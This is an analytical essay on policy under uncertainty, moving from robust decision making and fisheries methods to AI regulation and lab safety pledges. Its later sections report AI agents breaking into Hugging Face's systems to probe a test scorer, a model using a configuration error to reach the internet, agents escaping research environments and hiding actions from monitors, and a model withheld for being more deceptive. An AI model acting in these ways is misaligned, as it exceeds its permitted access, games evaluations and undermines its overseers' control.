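Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *robust decision making* for planners who cannot agree on probabilities. The method starts from candidate policies and looks for the conditions under which each one fails, whereas planners usually settle on a best-estimate future and then find the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making when the future is too uncertain for the usual approach. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert,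 2025) calls the quest for predictions counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change.

Real applications use thousands or millions of simulated futures, according to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a guide for climate planners. Nine are enough to show the steps on the platform.

1. *Frame the decision.* The people involved list the policies, the facts they are unsure of and what counts as good enough. Here the horizon is 40 periods, and a policy is good enough in a given world if its average result is within 15 units per period of the best fixed pressure for that world. The candidates are fixed caps of 4, 5 and 8.33, and the last section's stepwise trial, with five-period waits and a stop at 7. If harm appears, the trial goes back one unit for good.
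2. *Run every policy in every world.* One of the nine worlds is smooth. The others have thresholds at 4.5, 5.5 and so on up to 11.5. Crossings are reversible and harm shows after five periods.
3. *Find out what the failures have in common.* Analysts call this step scenario discovery. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies it to a plan for reducing stress in Copenhagen, describes it as identifying the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives.
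4. *Repair the policy and run it again.*
5. *Show the remaining trade-offs* to the people who have to decide.

Step 2 gives these results:

| Policy | Worlds within 15 units of the best | Worlds within 10 units | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 4 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 18 |
| Cap of 5 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 97 |
| Cap of 8.33 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 98 |
| Stepwise trial | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 14.7 |

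The trial does best, so step 3 is to vary the harm's delay and reversibility to find when the trial fails. It fails if T is below 7 and the harm either takes more than five periods to appear or doesn't end when the pressure comes down. With T above 7, or in the smooth world, neither delay nor reversibility matters much.

For step 4, the platform could test each increase on a tenth of its viewers for ten periods before moving everyone else. With a ten-period delay, the largest shortfall is then 10.4, or 12.7 if a crossing harms the test group permanently. Both figures assume that the harm stays within the test group. A regulator who doubts that could investigate it first and leave the exact value of T for later.

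Robust decision making needs no probabilities as inputs, but *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) notes that exploring many futures takes a lot of computing. Choosing which worlds to test also brings probabilities back in. Eight of the nine worlds above have a threshold. If eight had been smooth and one had a threshold, the cap of 8.33 would have passed in nearly all of them. The results also depend on the chosen limit of 15. With a limit of 10, the stepwise trial fails in three worlds.

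Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine the principle behind the method, which they call *robust satisficing*. Roughly, it favours a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures over the one with the best expected result. They find that the principle can take several forms and use ideas from decision theory and voting theory to choose among them. Counting worlds, as in the table, is like holding a yes-or-no vote among them on each policy, so much depends on which worlds are included.

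*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI governance research groups share a software model and use it to test policies on thousands of scenarios. The model would have to include how proxies fail, but experiments on this have so far mostly used small or simulated systems.

Fisheries scientists use a related method called *management strategy evaluation*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as comparing candidate harvest rules on simulated fish stocks. An analyst typically builds several simulated stocks, including pessimistic ones, and generates a survey with realistic errors for each simulated year. The harvest rule is applied only to that survey. For example, it might cut fishing when the estimated stock falls below a reference point. The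 simulated fleet then catches what the rule allows, and the stock responds before the next year's survey. After many runs, the analyst compares the rules by their catches and by how often the stocks collapsed.

The method is useful for choosing an adaptive policy because it simulates the survey. A rule that works with exact, prompt readings may fail when they are noisy or late, as the correction loop did. Before relying on its own triggers, a developer could test them the same way, on a simulated platform with a hidden threshold, giving them only the survey numbers.

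Lapeyrolerie and colleagues give an example with a tipping point. The environmental stress on an ecosystem starts at 0.19, in arbitrary units, and rises every year unless a manager pays to hold it back. The ecosystem collapses at about 0.215 and recovers only if the stress falls to 0.165. Under one rule, the manager spends just enough to cancel each year's rise. Under the other, which a reinforcement-learning system found by trial in the simulator, the manager spends nothing while the ecosystem is in very good condition, spends heavily as it nears the tipping point, and keeps spending for a while after a collapse.

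In 100 simulated runs, the constant rule left the ecosystem so close to the edge that random shocks tipped most runs over, and it was then too weak to bring them back. The learned rule cost more at first but overtook the constant one after about 200 steps. Only three runs declined so far that it stopped intervening. The comparison favours a policy that keeps a safety margin and responds strongly when triggered over one that only stops things getting worse. But the learned rule was trained and tested in the same simulator, and it received the state of the ecosystem without delay or error. It was also optimizing a reward, and Lapeyrolerie and colleagues ask what would happen if that reward were the wrong one.

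### Combining protections

People who manage risk in practice seldom rely on one rule. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) draws on interviews with practitioners in two fields, who used very similar strategies: several layers of defence, designs that tolerate error, and the ability to recover. A regulator can build a mixed policy for a proxy-optimizing system in the same way, provided it knows which shape of gap each part protects against.

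A cap with a fixed review date guards against a threshold above the cap, and the review date limits the loss if no threshold exists. If divergence is smooth, viewers lose 451 units in total under a cap of 4 that lasts 40 periods. If a review after ten periods finds good evidence that divergence is smooth and lets the platform go to 8.33, the loss is 113. A fixed date is better than a promise to review "when evidence allows", because people who like the cap may never find the evidence sufficient.

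Triggers agreed in advance, such as a fall of four units in well-being, mainly protect against smooth divergence. They make the platform optimize less while the loss is still small, without an argument about whether the reading counts. They also help with a threshold if the harm appears quickly and ends when the platform optimizes less. If the harm is delayed or permanent, the platform responds only after the damage is done.

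A control population helps whether the gap grows smoothly or breaks at a threshold. Suppose the platform runs at 7 but keeps a random tenth of viewers at 4. If 7 is safe, this lowers the average outcome across all viewers by 1.35 units per period. If the threshold T lies between 4 and 7 and the harm doesn't spread to the control group, it raises the average by 8.65 units per period for as long as the harm lasts, and comparing the groups helps reveal the harm.

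Using several metrics can protect against breaks caused by rare, large errors in one of them, depending on how the metrics are combined. An example is the minute-counter fault that affected one clip in a thousand and left the top thousandth with an average quality of 50. Suppose the platform also measures how often viewers of each clip come back the next day, and this measure has an equally rare and unrelated fault. If the platform ranks clips by the lower of the two scores, the top thousandth has an average quality of about 99.9, because only one clip in a million has both faults. If it ranks them by the average of the two scores, the top thousandth has an average quality of only 75, because one large error still lifts a clip above every correctly measured clip. Neither method helps if both metrics depend on the same faulty clock.

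Spending on reversibility and faster detection mainly protects against a threshold. In the nine-world test, the stepwise trial lost about 2.4 units per period for each extra period of delay when T was between 4 and 7. This spending also helps a little in the smooth world, where late readings make the correction loop overshoot.

Combining the triggers, the control group and the review adds less protection if all three depend on the same survey, because a bias in that survey disables them all.

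### Acting on thin evidence in AI policy

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may expose society to serious harm.

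The report gives several reasons why evidence is slow to arrive. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. Because models increasingly recognise tests, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Changes in the target also may not show up in test scores. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

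Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so their dilemma leaves governments with two bad options, acting early or waiting for evidence. The best reply is that governments can improve both options. A measure that expires unless renewed is much harder to entrench, and governments can influence how quickly evidence arrives.

The second point is the main argument of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce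 the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, monitoring after release and whistleblower protection.

Advocates of precaution also argue that the existing evidence is biased towards reassurance, because companies choose what to disclose and harms that are easy to measure get more study than harms that aren't. A system can also work for years before it fails suddenly. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that record led engineers to neglect warnings. Those successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on every launch, nine launches in a row would succeed about one time in 20.

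Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. That is a good reason to look at who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular request is wrong. In one of the articles they criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, ask for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues come close to this position in their concession about substantive rules.

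They expect two objections to their 15 goals. Developers may find the rules burdensome, but leading companies have already promised to do many of these things. The rules may also lead to stricter ones, but they answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. A stronger objection is that reports cannot stop a system from crossing a threshold. If the platform has to report its pressure, the regulator learns that it is running at 8. If the gap grows smoothly, the regulator still has plenty of time to act. If there is a threshold at 7 and the harm is permanent, the report comes too late to prevent it. Process rules are therefore enough only where mistakes are small or reversible, and elsewhere the argument for a cap has to rest on other grounds.

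Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", their term for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on releasing model weights. They recommend policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Early-warning systems, research funding, transparency requirements and reporting of harmful events meet this standard however AI develops. Some of their other proposals don't, such as releasing models openly, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They say policymakers should pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

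In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that governments may have to keep some AI products off the market because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. They reply that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would gain little time. They also argue that a restriction depends on a single barrier, which one advance that makes training cheaper could remove. They want governments to work instead on better defences for hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

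They acknowledge that resilience has its own problem, because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together and the American government has not been good at that. If governments don't build the defences, the choice is between a weak restriction and nothing. *Radical Optionality*, a policy essay on the same uncertainty, likewise favours building the capacity to govern AI while keeping options open, and warns that delay also has risks.

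Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions also fits some systems much better than others. One sign of an "extraordinary" intervention, in their view, is that it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a toolmaker because criminals may misuse the tool. A cap on the video platform would restrict the company whose own recommender does the harm. They also treat social media as a case where market forces probably failed to align revenue with social benefit and regulators acted too slowly, partly because harm is so hard to attribute to a product. A review of their essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws on the harms of present-day AI.

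### Do they disagree about the shape, about reversibility or about values?

Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan all favour more transparency. Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. The three disagree mainly about what to do before that evidence exists.

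Part of the disagreement is about whether the gap grows smoothly or breaks at a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble to show itself early. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The stepped-pressure trial also relies on early failures, and it works if failures at low stakes resemble failures at high stakes. The Challenger example is the opposite case, with a clean record until the disaster. Experiments can narrow this disagreement, for instance by testing whether systems that break at high pressure gave any sign at lower levels. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, the systems gave no such sign.

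The two sides also worry about different irreversible mistakes. Casper and colleagues fear a harm that nobody can undo. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would permanently expand government power, as each new technology brought new demands for control. Both fears have some basis. In the 1990s, the American government eventually abandoned its restrictions on encryption software, but only after court rulings and changes of policy. An expiry date on a cap partly addresses the fear of permanent restrictions, and evidence about how well people recover once pressure falls would partly address the fear of irreversible harm.

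The remaining disagreement is about values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who accepts this will want stronger grounds for a cap than for a subsidy with the same expected benefit. In the platform example, suppose a regulator assigns a loss of 2 to each unit of pressure that a cap forbids, for the lost freedom alone. If that regulator thinks a threshold is 30 per cent likely, the best cap is 7.2. A second regulator, who gives no extra weight to freedom and thinks a threshold is only 10 per cent likely, would choose 7.4, which is nearly the same cap despite a much lower estimate of the danger. If the second regulator also thought a threshold was 30 per cent likely, the choice would be 5.5, and the two could end up arguing about evidence that neither disputes. It would help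 if each regulator stated the probability of a threshold separately from the weight given to freedom.

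## How laws and company commitments combine caps with monitoring

Legislators and AI companies have already had to choose between caps and monitoring, usually without knowing whether the gap between the proxy and the real goal would grow smoothly or break at a threshold. Their rules differ in what they limit, what they require anyone to monitor, how fast a finding changes behaviour, who has to prove safety, and which kind of gap they suit.

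### The EU's yearly cycle for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, such a platform must assess at least once a year whether its design, including its recommender, creates systemic risks, among them serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Under Article 37, the platform must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has met its duties. The European Commission enforces the rules and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

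The cycle resembles the loop of acting, monitoring and revising that suits a gap that grows smoothly. But the Act specifies no measure of well-being, no baseline and no measured level that triggers a change, so each platform largely decides for itself how to look for harm.

TikTok is the nearest real case to the platform in the worked example. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is content about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok offers a "not interested" button. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time, the proxy, than to users' express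 wishes.

The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a ranking signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, TikTok could still optimize just as hard for a close substitute, as it could after a ban on any ranking signal. Regular tests would help more, provided they measure how users are doing as well as how varied their clips are.

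An earlier preliminary finding, from February 2026, was about addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the largest possible fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok has rejected both findings and, in its reply to the later one, called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" (quoted in Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

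The procedure is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took almost three years to reach a preliminary, non-binding finding on the feed. By that point, only the part about advertising transparency had ended, with binding commitments in December 2025, according to the timeline in ČT24's Czech news report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. The Commission's first fine under the Act, against the social network X, came about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide on the February finding against TikTok in mid-2027 and on the November one in the spring of 2028. By then, a platform that replaced its ranking model every month would have gone through about 50 versions since the case began.

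The Act can also work much faster. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos and so put optimization pressure directly on the proxy. Article 34 requires a risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, and TikTok had not submitted one. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok withdrew it within days, and the withdrawal became legally binding 105 days after the case began. The Commission did not have to show harm, because the missing assessment was itself a breach. However, this faster route depends on someone noticing a distinct new feature, and a recommender that changes a little every week may never have one.

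Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the November findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds, since Articles 34 and 35 bind them too. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites Amnesty International research, first published in 2023, on how TikTok's feed drew children towards depressive content, and calls for clear, binding design rules to replace piecemeal fixes. The three years between that research and the Commission's finding support Dittmer's argument about speed, but they do not show which design rule would work. A rule for all platforms would also need independent measurement of well-being, which the present cycle lacks.

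### Feed laws for minors in New York and California

Two American states have passed the kind of rule Dittmer asks for, though only for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing people under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user chose to follow. Platforms also need a parent's consent to send them notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, signed three months later, has a similar ban.

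For minors, these laws cap the pressure from personalization close to zero. Platforms may still show them clips in chronological order or from accounts they follow. Legislators did not need to locate a threshold because the laws ban personalization at any level. But parents can lift the cap for their own child by giving consent, even though they have no better evidence than the regulator about what higher pressure would do. A precautionary policy would require evidence of safety before loosening the cap.

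Both laws are weak on monitoring. They require platforms to find out who is a minor and who has consent, but not to measure whether children sleep better without a personalized feed. The laws create good conditions for measuring this, because some children in New York would have the personalized feed and others would not, and children across the state border could serve as a further comparison. A legislature could have required a survey of all these groups at little cost.

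The burden of proof is also unusual, because if a feed is speech, the American constitution protects it and the state has to justify the restriction in court. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued California on that ground. On December 31, 2024, a federal judge left the feed ban standing but blocked the limits on notifications and a duty to disclose how many minors use each service. In September 2025 the appeals court also let the feed ban stand and blocked only a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. It reasoned that whether a feed is speech depends on how each company's algorithm works, so an association cannot settle the question for all its members together. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately.

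New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules for it. The attorney general published a draft in September 2025, so the law could not take effect until nearly two years after the governor signed it. A simple ban can therefore take as long to change a feed as an investigation under the DSA, though it then applies to every platform at once.

### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

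The EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models are built much more explicitly around thresholds. The AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. In August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

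Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk for its models, mostly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer decides beforehand which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin that is appropriate to the risk and allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, or somebody may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

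This is the clearest use of a safety margin in any of the regimes, and it covers more than the fisheries formula, which allows only for errors in measuring the stock. But the Code gives no number or formula for the margin. Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 200 on some test. It thinks the true score may be a fifth higher than the measured one, and that later improvements may add another quarter. A cautious developer would allow for both in full and stop at 133, since 133 × 1.2 × 1.25 is about 200. Another might treat the two as independent errors that are rarely both at their worst, combine them statistically, and stop at 150. Both could say that they had applied an appropriate margin. A third that made no allowance for later improvements would stop at 167, and might be hard to fault before the next model arrives.

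The developer does the testing, makes the decision, and then sends the AI Office a report. Outside evaluators take part in many cases. After a serious incident, the developer has between two and fifteen days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the DSA, but they apply to notification. The Code sets no equally short deadline for stopping.

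### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies also set caps for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause scaling its models whenever their capabilities outpaced its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. If Anthropic had kept that promise strictly, the policy would have been fully precautionary, with a cap at each level of capability that only evidence of safeguards could lift.

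Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace. Its reasoning resembles that of the fishery manager who faces the same chance of collapse whatever the catch, and it is sound if the risk doesn't depend on what Anthropic does. The change also means that the pledge lapses when two companies are level, which is when both have the strongest reason to hurry.

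In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals with dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence". It compared the method with the reward programmes it had run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

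That is a good record of monitoring, and outsiders can check the dates. But the goals concern the safeguards, so the archive does not track whether divergence is growing. The company can also miss a goal's date or rewrite the goal while training continues, whereas under the old pledge a missing safeguard would have stopped the scaling. The approach suits risk that grows gradually enough for a dated plan to keep up.

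Anthropic has since moved part of the way back. Its October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). At the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, it will move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive, not a response to a particular security or safety risk.

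Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. If the waiting period should be about three times the average detection delay, 14 days is enough for problems that take less than five days to detect on average. If the average were ten days, a quarter of problems would still be undetected when the wait ended.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

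OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has stopped training twice. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were under pressure to raise a score, and the evaluation group METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked.

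Separately, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both as causes of a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence that its safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

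OpenAI also set a trigger for pausing activity in future incidents. Detectors that read the model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

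OpenAI began its second pause on 20 September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model queried a public chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found software flaws and configuration errors that let them do so. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

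OpenAI itself decided that this was enough. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and an hour-long alarm procedure doesn't help with actions that never reach the monitor. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

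Both pauses suit a threshold when people can quickly see that a system has crossed it and can reverse the crossing, as with an escape from a closed environment. Neither would have been long enough to reveal a slower harm. In the September case, the reported conditions for resuming were about containment. Meeting them shows that the models would find it harder to get out, but reveals much less about why a model tried.

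### Safety cases before training

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter order of events. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

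*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's training safety procedure. The documents cover how the model is trained to behave, how it is contained and how staff monitor it. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report looking for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each have a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a new problem that undermines the safety case triggers a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

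Here the people who want to add optimization pressure bear the burden of proof, as they would under the Wingspread statement, although those judging their case work for the same company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case is strongest where engineers know how a system fails, so it is worst at covering an unknown threshold. A good dissenting report might therefore start with what the team has assumed about the next level of capability and why.

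OpenAI has since acted on parts of the proposal. In September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by Mowshowitz. This comparison with a baseline took place before release, and OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before its own staff can use a model outside research, and another before public release.

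### Why one company's cap erodes

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, complains that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses loses ground, while everyone benefits from the lower risk, including rivals that kept going. The same is true of monitoring. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute bill for a task, a rival that skips it can do a fifth more of that work on the same budget.

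Some incentives have the opposite effect. Amodei argues that good practice spreads because job candidates tell other employers why they turned them down, and those employers then become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but says that racing to build powerful AI in order to set a good example also leads others to race. Both effects are plausible, but neither writer measures them. Amodei doesn't rely on example alone, and most of the proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) concern legislation. He wants measures such as mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company.

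The 2026 pauses were also easier than they might have been. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had a clear lead and was in a position to hold back its own next models. Two months later, Anthropic paused releases. This could be the start of reciprocal restraint, but a company with a lead loses least by waiting, and it is not yet known whether a company that is behind would do the same.

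### Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups of ten contribute toward a shared threshold. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pot, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each player. If the total fell short of the threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own share, but neither was binding.

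In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In another, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was fixed at €15, and the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the last version, both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

When groups knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to cooperate to stay on the safe side of it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

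The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each, the tenth can reach it by giving 15 chips for €6. Giving nothing saves the €6 but forfeits €0.75 from the pot and brings the €15 loss, so a player who trusts the others will give. If the threshold may instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has already given more than 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player, and returns €0.05 from the pot. The player therefore gains €0.20 from a chip that may cost €1, while the group as a whole gains €2. All ten would be better off if everyone gave all 20 chips, but nobody gains by giving a €1 chip alone.

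By the same sums, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, because €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, must come to at least €1. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 130–170 would therefore not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width in a second experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), and found such a dividing line. Groups facing a narrow range often avoided the threshold, while groups facing a wide one almost inevitably crossed it.

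### How far the result carries over to firms

The experiments probably understate the difficulty for AI companies in one respect, because every player bore the full loss. In the version with a known threshold, giving is better than withholding only if a player would lose more than €5.25. A company that bears a third of the harm it causes, equivalent to €5 in the experiment, would withhold even if it knew exactly where the threshold was. Viewers bear most of the harm from the video platform, and the public would bear most of the harm from an AI system that attacked a power grid.

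Companies also can't make up for one another as the players in the experiment could. Nine players could reach 150 chips without the tenth by giving about 17 each, but if one developer trains a model past a dangerous threshold, the others can't undo that by holding back.

Other differences favour the companies. The players met only once, whereas a handful of AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, watch each other's releases and can respond to restraint by holding back too. Governments can also change the payoffs. In the version with the unknown threshold, a penalty of just over €0.80 for each expensive chip withheld would make it worth giving. The penalty would work even though nobody knows where the threshold lies, because it depends only on the number of chips withheld, which the group can count.

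This is the best argument for a shared cap at an agreed number, even an arbitrary one. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a cap based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it wasn't trained on. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own measure, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce important results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

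The proposal treats each new ability as appearing at a level nobody could specify beforehand, which is the threshold case. It therefore sets the cap where people can coordinate, which may not be where the danger starts. Pachocki concedes several weaknesses, including that companies use different test data and that perplexity doesn't capture gains made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

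David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. A company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens reports a loss of 0.77 per token, and one that splits it into 1,500 reports 0.67. With a limit at 0.70, only the second has to stop. Measuring the loss per word would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment is easy. In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could deliberately raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing its useful ability, and that the limit would not restrict any later training.

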